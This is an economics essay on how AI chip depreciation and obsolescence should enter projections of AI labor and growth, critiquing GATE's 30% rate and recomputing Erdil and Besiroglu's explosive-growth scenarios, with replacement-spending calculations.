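Suppose a company owns 1,000 new accelerators that cost $42,000 each, and the manufacturer releases a chip that does twice the work for the same price. Nobody will pay more than $21,000 for one of the old chips, so the company's chips have lost at least $21 million in value. But all 1,000 still work as well as before, and next year's chip budget will buy twice as much computing as the company had planned.

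A projection of AI labor should include this progress only once, as a fall in c, the cost of setting up an AI worker. Also adding the $21 million loss to the depreciation rate would subtract AI workers that are still running, a mistake economists worked out how to avoid long before AI ran on GPUs.

### Progress that arrives with new machines

In the economist Robert Solow's 1957 model of growth, better technology makes both old and new machines more productive. In *After "Technical Progress and the Aggregate Production Function"*, Solow (2001) recalls a second paper, published in 1960, in which new technology has no effect until somebody invests in it. His example is the jet engine, which did not raise productivity until airlines bought jets. Economists call this approach vintage capital theory, because each machine keeps the technology of the year it was built.

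Greenwood and Jovanovic (2001), in *Accounting for Growth*, write the 1960 model's law for capital as

dk/dt = iq − δk

Here k is the capital stock, i is investment, q is the amount of new capital that one unit of investment buys, and δ is the rate of physical depreciation. A unit of new capital costs 1/q. Progress affects the equation only by raising q. If q doubles, the prices of new capital and of every old machine halve, but k doesn't change. The model measures capital by the work it does, so a machine that does twice the work of another counts as twice as much capital, and old and new machines can be added up in a single stock.

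Solow points out that the same equation covers two kinds of progress, one in which the same machines get cheaper to make and one in which machines cost the same but do more. Nobody can tell the two apart from economy-wide totals and price indexes, because capital of a given quality gets cheaper in both. But the difference matters for AI chips when a data center has no spare power.

Solow's idea attracted little interest for decades because its effects barely showed in the data. If investment grows steadily, the average age of machines stays about the same, and the economy looks alike whether or not progress comes through new machines. *Long-Run Implications of Investment-Specific Technological Change* (Greenwood, Hercowitz and Krusell, 1997) helped revive the idea by separating growth due to better equipment from growth due to general gains in productivity. Using the same framework, Greenwood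 and Jovanovic found that equipment had become about 4% cheaper a year relative to consumer goods since the Second World War, and that this accounted for 63% of American growth.

They put the physical depreciation of equipment at 12.4% a year. Wrongly adding the 4% annual fall in price would raise that to 16.4%, a modest error. The error is much larger for AI chips because their prices fall faster than the chips physically wear out. If computing gets 30% cheaper a year and 2% of chips fail, the same mistake gives a depreciation rate of 32% instead of 2%.

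### The yearly cost of using a chip

Obsolescence does belong in the cost of owning a chip. Whelan gives the standard formula, which goes back to the economist Dale Jorgenson:

u = p(r + δ + f)

u is the cost of using a machine for a year, p is its price, r is the interest rate or the return that investors require, δ is the rate of physical loss, and f is the rate at which new machines of the same quality get cheaper. For a $42,000 chip and a required return of 15%, the formula gives:

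| Part of the cost | Yearly rate | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Return for investors | 15% | $6,300 |
| Chips that fail | 2% | $840 |
| New computing gets cheaper | 30% | $12,600 |
| Total | 47% | $19,740 |

That comes to $2.25 an hour before electricity and other running costs, more than the $1.42 in the earlier comparison of H100s and B200s, which assumed steady rents for five years. An owner who expects rents to fall by 30% a year has to earn more at the start.

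Rapid progress therefore makes computing expensive to own in any one year, but its price p keeps falling. Without progress, the chip would cost 17% of its price, or $7,140, every year. With progress, the same amount of computing costs $19,740 in the first year, $13,818 in the second, $9,673 in the third and $6,771 in the fourth. From the fourth year on, users pay less than they would if chips never became obsolete.

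The accumulation law for capacity has no place for r or f. Capacity falls only when a chip fails or its owner switches it off. In a fleet of 1,000 chips, the two measures separate quickly:

| | Market value | Chips working |
|---|---|---|
| At purchase | $42.0 million | 1,000 |
| After one year | $28.8 million | 980 |
| After three years | $13.6 million | 941 |

After the first year, 98% of the chips still work and each is worth 70% of what it cost. Their total market value has therefore fallen by 31% (0.98 × 0.70 = 0.686), while their capacity has fallen by 2%.

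### Why old computers lost value

Splitting a price fall into wear and obsolescence is harder with real prices than with invented ones. The ideal test would compare the prices of two identical chips from the same production year, one new and one six years old. *Accounting for Obsolescence*, from the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis, notes that nobody can make this comparison, because machines from a given year are all the same age. Researchers instead compare old machines with newer, better ones and use statistics to remove the difference in quality.

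The American national accounts did this for computers in the 1990s and still showed depreciation of 30% a year for mainframes and 27% for terminals. If Solow's model were right, those rates would measure only wear, but Whelan thought they were far too high for that. The rates had also risen over time, even though computers had probably become more reliable. Machines also lost value faster as they got older.

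He explained all this by adding one assumption to Solow's model: a computer needs support, such as maintenance and technicians, that costs a fixed share of its purchase price each year. In the original model, a firm never scraps a working machine, because even a tiny income is better than none. With support costs, the firm retires the machine once it earns less than its support costs. Buyers see this coming, so the machine's price falls faster than its output and reaches zero at retirement.

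Whelan then looked for the combination of wear and support costs that best matched the observed prices:

| Equipment | Depreciation in the national accounts, 1997 | Best estimate of physical wear | Yearly support cost, share of purchase price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainframes | 30% | 0% | 17% |
| Terminals | 27% | 0% | 15% |
| Storage devices | 28% | 6% | 5% |
| Printers | 35% | 35% | 0% |

Printers are the exception, which he attributes to slower progress in printer technology, since it gave owners less reason to retire old ones. For the other three types, nearly all the loss of value came from expected retirement. The stock of working mainframes was 72% larger than the official figure, and the stock of storage devices was 24% larger. Correcting the stocks raised the estimated contribution of computers to American growth in 1996–1998 from 0.57 to 0.82 percentage points a year.

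Whelan had no price study for personal computers, so he used the mainframe figures. In *Why Do Computers Depreciate?*, Geske, Ramey and Shapiro (2004) later studied the resale prices of personal computers and found that age caused a negligible loss of value once they had accounted for obsolescence.

These studies give a reason to distrust any estimate of lost computing capacity based on prices, even when the researchers have adjusted for quality, although AI chips differ from office PCs and run much harder.

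### GATE's equations

Epoch AI's *GATE* simulation has almost the same law as Solow's 1960 model. Q is the world's compute stock in operations per year:

dQ/dt = I·H − δQ

I is investment in new chips, and H is price-performance, the operations per year that a dollar of new hardware buys. H initially grows by 27.5% a year. A better chip raises H, so each dollar adds more to the stock, but it doesn't increase the operations that already installed chips can perform.

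Better software works differently. *GATE* multiplies the compute stock by software efficiency, S, to get "effective compute," C, which measures how much AI work the stock can support. It changes according to

dC/dt = gₛC − δC + I·H·S

where gₛ is the growth rate of software efficiency. The first term applies to the whole stock, because a company can load a better model onto any chip it owns. Solow had mentioned this possibility for other machines: if owners can cheaply retrofit old equipment with new technology, it matters much less that the equipment is old.

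At GATE's starting rate for software progress, 70% a year, better software more than makes up for lost chips. Suppose a company with 1,000 chips buys no more for a year. If it loses 2% of them, the rest can do as much work by the end of the year as 1,970 chips did at the start. With losses of 30%, the figure is still about 1,490. The equation somewhat overstates what old chips can do, since some software gains depend on number formats that only newer chips support.

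GATE also makes fast purchases more expensive, to reflect bottlenecks in chip manufacturing, which makes the depreciation rate matter more. The extra cost depends on how large total purchases, including replacements, are relative to existing capacity. At the default settings, a world that loses 30% of its compute each year has to spend 69% of the stock's list price annually to keep the stock from shrinking. A world that loses 2% has to spend about 2.1%. Losses that are 15 times as large therefore cost 33 times as much to replace.

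### Where the 30% comes from

If the 30% depreciation rate in *GATE* covers obsolescence as well as physical wear, as its main text indicates, the equation counts obsolescence twice, because the stock is measured in operations per year and H already includes the improvements in new chips. Whelan, crediting earlier work by Stephen Oliner, warned that applying an ordinary depreciation rate to investment in quality-adjusted units would "double-count the effect of quality improvements."

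The size of the rate fits that reading. In GATE's setup, with 2% of chips failing, a chip's market value should fall at a rate of 27.5% plus 2%, or 29.5% a year. So 30% would be almost exactly right for a stock measured in dollars.

But the appendix to *GATE* derives the rate from hardware failures alone. It cites an average life of about 2.8 years before failure for GPUs in the Titan supercomputer and converts this to roughly 0.3 a year (1/2.8 is actually 0.36). If the rate came from this calculation, it doesn't include obsolescence, and the description in the main text is wrong.

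The failure rate of 0.3 a year is also much too high. Titan would have had about 30,000 failures at that rate, roughly one for every GPU it ever held, but Min and colleagues counted only about 4,220.

The 2.8 years may be the average age of only the GPUs that failed, which would leave out those still working when the lab shut the machine down. If 10 light bulbs out of 100 burn out after an average of 2.8 years and the other 90 still work, the average bulb lasts much longer than 2.8 years. *GPU age-aware scheduling to improve the reliability of leadership jobs on Titan* reports that the lab replaced some GPUs before they failed, which could have lowered the figure further. Nvidia no longer made the part, so the lab could replace only the GPUs most likely to fail.

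So GATE's rate either counts obsolescence twice or greatly overstates how often chips break. The second is more likely, because the appendix gives an actual calculation. Either way, the equation removes 30% of the world's chips a year, when perhaps 1% to 5% fail.

### What the higher rate does to the compute stock

Suppose a company spends a constant $420 million a year on chips, spread evenly over the year. At today's price of $42,000 each, that buys 10,000 chips a year. Computing gets 30% cheaper each year, so a dollar buys 43% more computing after a year, a continuous growth rate, g, of 35.7%.

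In the long run the compute stock grows as fast as price-performance. Its growth is then gQ, and the equation for the compute stock becomes gQ = I·H − δQ. Rearranged, this gives

Q = I·H / (g + δ)

With δ at 2%, the company's stock is 10,000 ÷ 0.377, or about 26,500 of today's chips. With δ at 30%, it is 10,000 ÷ 0.657, or about 15,200. Using the higher rate understates the stock by 43%.

The result doesn't depend on the exact failure rate. A 30% depreciation rate understates the stock by 38% if 5% of chips fail each year, and by 32% if 9% fail. Slower hardware progress makes the error larger, because old chips make up more of the stock. At GATE's rate of hardware progress and 2% annual failures, the 30% rate understates the stock by 49%.

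The understatement is smaller when budgets grow fast. If the company doubled its spending every year, the understatement would be 21%, because most of its chips would be too new to have depreciated much at either rate. Spending by the largest AI companies in recent years has been closer to this than to a constant budget.

### When owners really do remove old chips

The best argument for a high depreciation rate is that owners of full data centers sometimes remove working chips to make room for better ones. In the earlier example of a 10-megawatt site, about 62% of the new B200s' capacity only made up for the H100s they replaced. A projection that subtracted only failed chips would count both sets, although the site can't power both.

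Solow's two kinds of progress have different effects on chip replacement. If manufacturers only made the same chip more cheaply, a new chip would do no more work per kilowatt than an old one, and owners would gain nothing by swapping them. Owners of full sites remove old chips because new ones do more work per kilowatt. The loss of capacity therefore depends on gains in performance per watt, while the loss of market value depends on both those gains and price-performance.

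Whelan's model can give a rough idea of how early owners would remove chips. It puts retirement at the age T that satisfies

e^(fT) = (r + δ + f)/s + 1 + f/(r + δ) × (1 − e^(−(r + δ)T))

where s is the yearly support cost as a share of the purchase price. The right side is what the chip must earn when new, as a multiple of its support cost, to repay its buyer. The left side is how far its earnings fall by age T. The two are equal when the chip earns just enough to cover its support.

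For a $42,000 chip that costs 32 cents an hour to run, s is about 6.7%. At a full site, the chip also occupies a slot that a new chip could use, and the profit the owner gives up works like an extra support cost. Whelan didn't apply the model this way, and the calculation assumes the slot's value stays constant. It still uses a 15% return, a 2% failure rate and computing that gets 30% cheaper a year.

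| Hourly value of the slot to a new chip | Retirement age | Company's stock, in today's chips | Constant depreciation rate that gives the same stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (spare power) | 6.5 years | 24,300 | 6% |
| $0.25 | 5.3 years | 22,900 | 8% |
| $1 | 3.8 years | 20,200 | 14% |
| $2 | 3.0 years | 18,000 | 20% |
| $4 | 2.3 years | 15,400 | 29% |

The reply is partly right, because retirement adds a few percentage points to the depreciation rate even where power is plentiful, and it can add far more at a full site. But a 30% rate would be justified only if owners everywhere scrapped working chips after a little over two years and a slot were worth about $4 an hour.

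On the five-year contracts described earlier, a B200 would earn between about 25 cents and $2 an hour after the costs of the chip and its power, corresponding to depreciation of 8% to 20%. At the short-term rents of November 2026, it would earn almost $8 an hour, enough to justify replacing chips even sooner than in the last row. But new chips were scarce then, which raised rents and kept many owners from replacing old chips. Rents that high are unlikely to last for years.

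The table also counts a removed chip as lost, but the chip stays in the world's compute stock if its owner sells it or moves it to a site with spare power. For a single constant rate covering the whole world, roughly 5% to 15% seems more defensible than 30%. The upper end applies only if most data centers are full, new chips are easy to buy and few old chips are reused elsewhere.

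## How depreciation changes projected growth

Erdil and Besiroglu treat depreciation as negligible in their main growth calculation. In a footnote, they add that even a loss of about 30% a year would allow explosive growth if people doubled their savings. The arithmetic is right, but few countries have ever saved that much. Depreciation removes between a sixth and two-fifths of the growth in their central case if the world's chips have a yearly loss of 5% to 15%, which seems more defensible, and everything else wears out somewhat too.

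### Deriving the growth rate

Erdil and Besiroglu start with an economy that produces output Y from workers L and other capital K, such as buildings and machines:

Y = A L^0.7 K^0.3

A is productivity. Adding 1% more workers raises output by 0.7%, and adding 1% more of other capital raises it by 0.3%. Doubling both doubles output. L includes human workers, but the calculation describes the long run, when AI workers would far outnumber them.

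People save a share s of output. A fraction f of those savings pays for AI workers, which cost c each to set up, and the rest pays for other capital. With separate depreciation rates for the two stocks, the accumulation laws are

dL/dt = s f Y/c − δ_L L

dK/dt = s(1 − f)Y − δ_K K

In the long run, output and both stocks grow at the same rate g. Investment in each stock then has to cover its losses as well as its growth:

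s f Y/c = (g + δ_L)L

s(1 − f)Y = (g + δ_K)K

Solve these for L and K and put the results into the production function. Y cancels because 0.7 and 0.3 add up to one, which leaves

(g + δ_L)^0.7 (g + δ_K)^0.3 = A s c^(−0.7) f^0.7 (1 − f)^0.3

Growth is fastest when f is 0.7, where the last two terms multiply to 0.54. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate A from the American economy of 2019, in which about 180 million workers and $70 trillion of capital produced $20 trillion of output. That makes A about 2,337, and 2,337 times 0.54 is 1,262. If both stocks depreciate at the same rate δ, the result is

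g = 1,262 × s × c^(−0.7) − δ

### The $15,000 case

Erdil and Besiroglu's central estimate is that an AI worker costs $15,000. Raising 15,000 to the power of 0.7 gives 838, so the formula becomes

g = 1.5s − δ

The 1.5 is the ratio of yearly output to the cost of the AI workers and capital that produce it. In the long run, each $15,000 AI worker has about $6,400 of other capital to work with, and together they produce about $32,000 a year. An economy that saves a fifth of its output can therefore buy new AI workers and capital worth 30% of its existing stock every year, so the stock grows by 30% minus depreciation.

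| Savings rate | Growth with no depreciation | With 10% depreciation | With 30% depreciation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30% | 20% | 0% |
| 30% | 45% | 35% | 15% |
| 40% | 60% | 50% | 30% |

With a 20% savings rate and 30% depreciation, all of the economy's savings go to replacing depreciated capital. Saving 40% brings growth back to 30%, according to the footnote. Erdil and Besiroglu note that some East Asian countries have saved that much, but 20% is closer to the historical norm in the West.

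(These are continuous rates, so 30% compounds to 35% over a full year. Erdil and Besiroglu compare the continuous rate with the 30% threshold for explosive growth, and the calculations below do the same.)

Depreciation also lowers the price at which AI workers would set off explosive growth. At a 20% savings rate, that price is about $15,000 with no depreciation, $10,000 with 10% depreciation, and $5,600 with 30%. The last figure is well under half the first because cheaper workers raise growth less than proportionally, so their cost has to fall by a factor of 2.7 to double growth before subtracting depreciation.

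If computing keeps getting cheaper, a lower threshold delays explosive growth. Erdil and Besiroglu expected hardware prices to halve every two and a half years. At that pace, the cost of an AI worker would fall from $15,000 to $10,000 in a year and a half, and to $5,600 in about three and a half years. Even a 30% depreciation rate would then postpone explosive growth by a few years without preventing it.

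### Chips wear out faster than buildings

The footnote applies 30% annual depreciation to AI workers and to all other capital, which can't be right for the other capital. At that rate, the United States would have to spend $21 trillion a year to maintain its $70 trillion of capital, more than its entire output in 2019. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), which models separate stocks of robots and AI computing hardware, uses 5% a year for robots and other physical equipment and calls that the standard rate.

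For unequal rates, Erdil and Besiroglu's general formula subtracts a weighted average of the two. With 30% for AI workers and 5% for other capital, the average is 22.5%, which leaves growth of 7.6%. But their formula fixes the mix of AI workers and other capital at the level that suits equal rates. When AI workers wear out faster, the economy ends up with fewer of them for each dollar of other capital. At $15,000 per worker, the exact condition is

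(g + δ_L)^0.7 (g + δ_K)^0.3 = 1.5s

The table's figures are a new calculation, based on solving this equation with Erdil and Besiroglu's inputs, a savings rate of 20% and 5% depreciation on other capital. Erdil and Besiroglu don't solve the equation themselves.

| Yearly loss of AI workers | Long-run growth | Cost per AI worker at which growth reaches 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 27% | $13,200 |
| 5% | 25% | $12,100 |
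| 10% | 22% | $10,600 |
| 15% | 18% | $9,400 |
| 30% | 10% | $7,100 |

A 30% loss of AI workers alone leaves the economy growing by about 10% a year, several times faster than any rich country today. That is far below explosive growth but well above the standstill in the equal-rates case. If the right depreciation range for chips is 5% to 15%, growth is between 18% and 25%.

Investors might not put exactly 70% of their money into AI. In Korinek and Suh's 2024 model, investors favor compute until its return falls to that of other capital. Under that rule, with losses of 30% for AI workers and 5% for other capital, about 85% of investment would go into AI workers and growth would be about 8% instead of 10%. The higher depreciation would matter little to investors, because both kinds of capital would return nearly 130% a year after losses. People would presumably also save more than 20% with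 returns that high.

### Updating the cost of an AI worker

The $15,000 figure treats the computation a dollar buys over three years as the amount it buys every year, and this matters as much as depreciation does. Erdil and Besiroglu start from an H100 that costs $30,000, uses another $30,000 of energy over three years, and runs at 40% of a peak speed of 4,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second. Over the three years, each dollar of the $60,000 total buys about 2.5 × 10^18 operations. They round this down to 2 × 10^18 but use it as an annual figure.

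They then divide the yearly computation of a human brain by that number and get $15,000. This is roughly the cost of running an AI worker for one year, but the accumulation law requires the cost of setting up a worker that keeps running. On their own inputs, an H100 can run 1.6 AI workers, so each worker takes about $19,000 of hardware, or $37,500 if the owner pays for three years of energy in advance. At 20% savings, growth before depreciation falls from 30% to 26% with the hardware cost alone, or to 16% with energy included, and neither rate is explosive.

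Their chip speed is also optimistic. Nvidia's figure of 4,000 trillion operations a second is a peak that applies only when half of the model's weights are zero, and the ordinary figure is about half that. A B200 does about 4,500 trillion ordinary 8-bit operations a second. The $4.5 million Blackwell rack from the earlier example costs $62,500 per GPU, including each GPU's share of the rest of the rack.

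There are at least three ways to turn that $62,500 into a cost per worker:

- Erdil and Besiroglu's method equates a worker with a brain that does 10^15 operations a second around the clock. At 40% of its peak speed, a B200 runs 1.8 such workers, for $34,700 each.
- People work only about 2,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year. A chip that never stops can therefore do the work of almost eight people, at $7,900 each.
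- Epoch AI's central estimate for OpenAI in 2025 works out to about 15 digital workers per H100. A B200 has 2.3 times the 16-bit speed of an H100, so each worker costs about $1,900.

The next table puts these costs into the exact condition, again with 20% savings and 5% depreciation on other capital.

| Cost per AI worker | Growth if 2% of AI workers are lost a year | If 10% are lost | If 30% are lost |
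|---|---|---|---|
| $34,700 | 14% | 8% | −1% |
| $15,000 (the original figure) | 27% | 22% | 10% |
| $7,900 | 44% | 39% | 26% |
| $1,900 | 126% | 120% | 107% |

Depreciation matters less as AI workers get cheaper. Raising depreciation from 2% to 30% a year eliminates all growth at $34,700 per worker, but only about a seventh of it at $1,900. A cheap worker earns back its cost so quickly that lasting three years instead of thirty makes little difference. Chip factories could not support growth rates anywhere near those in the bottom row, so something other than depreciation would limit growth in that case.

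The cost of an AI worker is much more uncertain than the depreciation rate. Epoch AI's 90% range for the number of digital workers implies a cost of $44 to $33,000 per worker. But those workers do only the tasks that AI could already do in 2025, while the growth formula assumes AI that can replace people throughout the economy. The cost could also be higher, because Erdil and Besiroglu cite a high-end estimate of the brain's computation that is ten times their central figure. At their prices, an AI worker would then cost $150,000, and growth would be only 6% before depreciation.

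Erdil and Besiroglu measure A in 2017 dollars, and prices have risen by roughly 30% since then. Adjusting for this is a smaller correction, and it would raise growth before depreciation by about a fifth in every row except the $15,000 one, which already uses older prices.

We also can't count on falling prices to make depreciation irrelevant. Tom Davidson's 2023 *Takeoff speeds report* estimated that renting enough A100s to match a brain cost about $10 an hour. The same amount of computing costs about $7.50 an hour on H100s, at late November 2026 rents and 40% of the chip's 16-bit speed. The price fell by only a quarter in more than three years. Davidson warned that strong demand for AI could push chip prices back up, and demand did push rents up in 2026.

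### When growth feeds on itself

The analysis so far assumes that doubling the economy's workers and capital doubles its output, so the growth rate doesn't depend on the economy's size. Erdil and Besiroglu also consider increasing returns. A larger economy can fund more research, which makes its workers and capital more productive, so doubling them more than doubles output. Growth then speeds up as the economy gets bigger.

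The paper relies on an estimate that, in the long run, a 1% increase in research effort raises American productivity by about 0.32%. With that estimate, growth accelerates if doubling workers and capital, with technology fixed, raises output by at least 60% (an exponent of 0.68). The proof leaves out depreciation. Adding it, which the paper doesn't do, changes the result in an important way.

Let X stand for the combined stock of AI workers and other capital, and let output be B X^m, where m is greater than one. Then

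dX/dt = sB X^m − δX

and the growth rate of the stock is

sB X^(m − 1) − δ

The first term rises with X while the second stays the same. They cancel out when the stock is

X* = (δ/sB)^(1/(m − 1))

Below X*, the economy can't produce enough to replace what it loses, so the stock shrinks. Output falls faster than the stock does, so the decline speeds up. Above X*, the economy produces more than it loses, so the stock grows, and its growth accelerates.

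Suppose m is 1.5, roughly what Erdil and Besiroglu's numbers imply if technology keeps pace with investment, and that today's stock is large enough to grow by 30% a year before depreciation. Growth in this model eventually becomes infinite, which can't happen in reality, but the time it takes is a convenient measure of how much depreciation slows growth.

| Depreciation rate | Minimum stock, as a share of today's | Years until growth becomes infinite |
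|---|---|---|
| 0% | None | 6.7 |
| 5% | 3% | 7.3 |
| 10% | 11% | 8.1 |
| 15% | 25% | 9.2 |
| 20% | 44% | 11.0 |
| 30% | 100% | Never |

Doubling the depreciation rate quadruples the minimum. Depreciation has little effect on an economy well above the minimum, where a rate of 10% delays the explosion by less than a year and a half. It has a large effect on an economy close to the minimum. At a rate of 30%, the economy in the table neither grows nor shrinks. It would eventually explode if its stock were slightly larger and decline if its stock were slightly smaller.

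A real decline is less likely than this suggests, for two reasons. Human workers would keep producing and investing whatever happened to the chips, so the stock of AI labor would settle at some low level instead of disappearing. Better technology also raises B, and with an exponent of 1.5, a 10% rise in B lowers the minimum by 17%.

Software has no such minimum, because it doesn't wear out. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) models AI systems that improve their own software, and its growth equation has no loss term. In its main example, software quality first doubles in 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. Growth becomes more than ten times faster in about 17 months. The example doesn't include limits on computing power, so chip failures can't slow this growth. But at that pace, software improvements would take less than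 three months to make up for the loss of 30% of the world's chips.

### What other growth models assume

Growth models use widely different depreciation rates for AI hardware. The table shows the effect of each rate in Erdil and Besiroglu's $15,000 case, with a 20% savings rate and 5% depreciation on other capital.

| Model | Yearly loss of AI hardware | Growth in the $15,000 case |
|---|---|---|
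| Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001) | None | 29% |
| *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* | 18% | 17% |
| *GATE* | 30% | 10% |
| Rice (2026) | About 40%, if depreciation explains the whole half-life | 6% |

Depreciation plays a different role in each of these models, so the last column doesn't show what they predict. In Hanson's model, depreciation would make no difference to long-run growth. He assumes diminishing returns, so adding machines can't sustain growth by itself. Growth comes mainly from falling computer prices, and people save however much it takes to keep interest rates steady. If computer prices halve every two years, machines that can replace human workers raise growth from 4.3% to 45% a year.

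Hanson's formula for the yearly cost of a computer is the same as Jorgenson's, but without physical losses. Including those losses would make computers more expensive to own, so the economy would have fewer of them at every date, but output would grow just as fast. For example, at an interest rate of 50%, which is plausible in an economy growing by 45% a year, losing 10% of computers to failure each year would make output about 12% lower than without failures. The economy would reach each level of output three and a half months later.

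In Erdil and Besiroglu's formula, growth comes entirely from reinvesting a fixed share of output, so depreciation reduces long-run growth. When growth comes instead from falling prices or rapidly rising investment, depreciation mostly reduces the level of output.

Investment has been rising in recent years. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a model of agreements to restrain AI development, treats installed compute as doubling every six months. It needs no separate depreciation rate because this growth is already net of losses. If spending kept growing at the same pace, raising the yearly loss from 2% to 30% would leave the world with 17% less compute at any given time. Compute would reach each level less than seven weeks later than it would with a 2% loss.

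Davidson's model of AI takeoff also covers too short a period for depreciation to matter much. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* reports a median of 3.6 years between AI that could automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them. If 10% of chips failed each year, about 70% of the original chips would still work at the end of that period. Meanwhile, in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson expects the effective computing power used in the largest training runs to grow more than fivefold each year.

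In Rice's model of investment cycles, half of any disturbance to the stock of AI capacity fades in about seven quarters, while conventional capital takes roughly a decade to adjust. If depreciation alone caused this fading, AI capacity would shrink by about a third in a year without new investment. He finds that when hardware is short-lived, even modest changes in total spending cause large swings in AI investment. Cutting depreciation by two percentage points a quarter has a modest benefit, worth as much to people as a 0.36% rise in consumption.

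Official depreciation rates have a different weakness, which is that they include obsolescence because they are based on the ages at which owners retire equipment. *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses American government rates to work out how fast a fully automated economy could reproduce itself. It assumes that technology doesn't change, so it subtracts some losses that wouldn't occur. The rates could also be too low, because machines might be run harder. If wear rose in proportion to use, growth would be about 9 percentage points lower in an economy whose factories never stopped. But with free labor, that economy would otherwise grow at a rate of 138% and double every six months, so the extra wear would make little difference.

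The largest loss rates come from theories of what a model is worth. Zhang and Zhang set one of their depreciation parameters to match how quickly older models such as GPT-3 lost market share. Growth projections should leave such losses out, because applying the 70% yearly loss from the earlier four-lab example would make growth in the $15,000 case slightly negative even if every chip still worked.

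### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that savings turn into working machines immediately. Growth is slower if investment adjusts to savings gradually. In Erdil and Besiroglu's central case, an adjustment time of a little over three years cuts growth from 30% to about 19%. They test gradual adjustment, which they think probably takes a few years, but their conclusion that the effect is small enough to ignore doesn't hold in this case.

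The test does not include depreciation. Adding a 10% loss for all capital lowers growth further, to about 12%. With an adjustment time of one year, growth would be 24% without depreciation and 16% with it. Delays and depreciation together can therefore reduce explosive growth to very fast growth, although neither seems enough to do so alone.

Robots could matter more than either. Erdil and Besiroglu's cost per worker covers computing but not a robot body, and they note that industrial robots for jobs such as spot welding cost on the order of $100,000 in 2015. If every AI worker needed one, the cost would rise from $15,000 to $115,000, and growth at 20% savings would drop to 7% before any depreciation. This is a pessimistic case, because a robot that works around the clock can do several people's jobs and mass production should make robots cheaper. But for physical work, the price and lifespan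 of the robot probably matter more than the lifespan of the chip.

The savings rate isn't fixed, either. *GATE* has a planner choose how much to save to maximize the value of consumption over time. Depreciation can also affect how much companies can invest. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* notes that replacing hardware often raises capital spending relative to revenue and leaves less cash for investors, even when a company is growing fast. This may make it harder for the company to raise money for expansion. Depreciation would then lower growth in two ways, by using up chips and by discouraging the investment that replaces them.

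Finally, in the formula, AI labor substitutes for other capital fairly easily. With a fixed number of factories, a hundred times as many workers would still produce 25 times as much. In Davidson's model, by contrast, even unlimited cognitive labor raises output only about fourfold when physical capital and technology are held fixed. In such an economy, AI workers would soon be plentiful compared with the buildings and machines they need. Losing a tenth of the chips would then reduce output only slightly, and the lifespan of factories would matter more.

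## Replacement spending when investment stops growing

Most AI chips now in use are less than two years old, so it hardly matters yet whether a chip lasts three years or six. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year. If it had always grown that fast and no chip had ever failed, 84% of the world's compute stock would date from the past two years. Purchases can't grow at that pace forever, and once growth slows, chip lifetimes will have a large effect on how much AI labor the world can keep running.

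### Three years or six

Suppose every chip works at full capacity until a fixed age. A six-year life keeps all the chips that a three-year life would keep, plus those between three and six years old. If purchases multiply by G every year, the older group has only 1/G³ times the capacity of the younger one, because it dates from three years earlier. The stock with a six-year life is therefore larger than the stock with a three-year life by a factor of

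1 + 1/G³ = 1 + e^(−3g)

where g is the continuous growth rate.

| Yearly growth in purchased capacity | Stock with a six-year life, relative to a three-year life |
|---|---|
| 6-fold (2023) | 1.005 |
| 2.5-fold (since 2024) | 1.06 |
| 49% | 1.30 |
| 10% | 1.75 |
| None | 2.00 |

Other estimates of recent growth lead to the same conclusion, since at each of these rates doubling the life of every chip from three years to six would add less than 7% to the compute stock. Epoch AI found that the world's stock tripled in 2025, and in November 2026 it reported that capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) estimates from electricity use that American AI compute grew 3.1-fold a year in 2024 and 2025.

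Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts retired chips in its totals, on the grounds that they have little effect while sales are growing. That is reasonable for now, but the error will grow when sales level off. Growth has slowed since 2023. Epoch AI sees signs of a further slowdown, though they aren't statistically significant and could reflect a lull between chip generations.

### The replacement share

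With a constant depreciation rate δ, a stock K that grows at rate g needs purchases of gK to grow and δK to make up for losses. The share of purchases that only replaces losses is

δ / (g + δ)

The table uses the 5% to 15% range that seems defensible for the world's chips, and GATE's 30%.

| Yearly growth in purchased capacity | Replacement share if 5% is lost a year | If 15% is lost | If 30% is lost |
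|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 5% | 14% | 25% |
| 49% | 11% | 27% | 43% |
| 10% | 34% | 61% | 76% |
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Chip makers could lose most of their sales without the compute stock shrinking. If the world's chip owners lost 15% of their capacity a year and bought only enough to replace it, they would buy 86% less than they do now (the 14% in the first row).

The 49% row shows roughly what would happen if budgets stopped growing but chips kept improving. According to Epoch AI, a dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49% more performance each year since 2023. At that pace, replacing the capacity of a six-year-old chip costs only 9% of what the old chip cost, so a company with a flat budget could still expand quickly. But price-performance improves unevenly. It barely moved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Blackwell. Between generations, a flat budget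 buys about the same capacity every year.

### When purchases level off

Spending could stop growing because investors lose patience. The five largest American technology companies spent $380 billion on capital investment in 2025, and forecasts for 2026 are about twice that. Wachter and Wachter argue in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (2026) that these companies risk bankruptcy unless their expected profits grow to match.

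Suppose annual purchases grow 2.5-fold a year until they reach 100 units of capacity, then stay at that level. The table assumes that every chip works until a fixed age.

| Years since purchases leveled off | Stock, three-year life | Replacement share | Stock, six-year life | Replacement share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 156 | 6% | 166 | 0.4% |
| 1 | 240 | 16% | 265 | 1% |
| 2 | 300 | 40% | 362 | 3% |
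| 3 | 300 | 100% | 456 | 6% |
| 4 | 300 | 100% | 540 | 16% |
| 5 | 300 | 100% | 600 | 40% |
| 6 | 300 | 100% | 600 | 100% |

The two stocks start out only 6% apart, but one ends up twice the size of the other. With a six-year life, replacements account for almost none of the purchases in the first three years and all of them by the sixth. A company that based its budget on the first three years would badly underestimate the cost of maintaining its fleet. Ignoring retirements would put the stock at 767 units after six years, which is 28% too high with a six-year life and more than two and a half times the actual stock with a three-year life.

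With a constant depreciation rate, fixed purchases of P a year also put a ceiling on the stock:

maximum stock = P / δ

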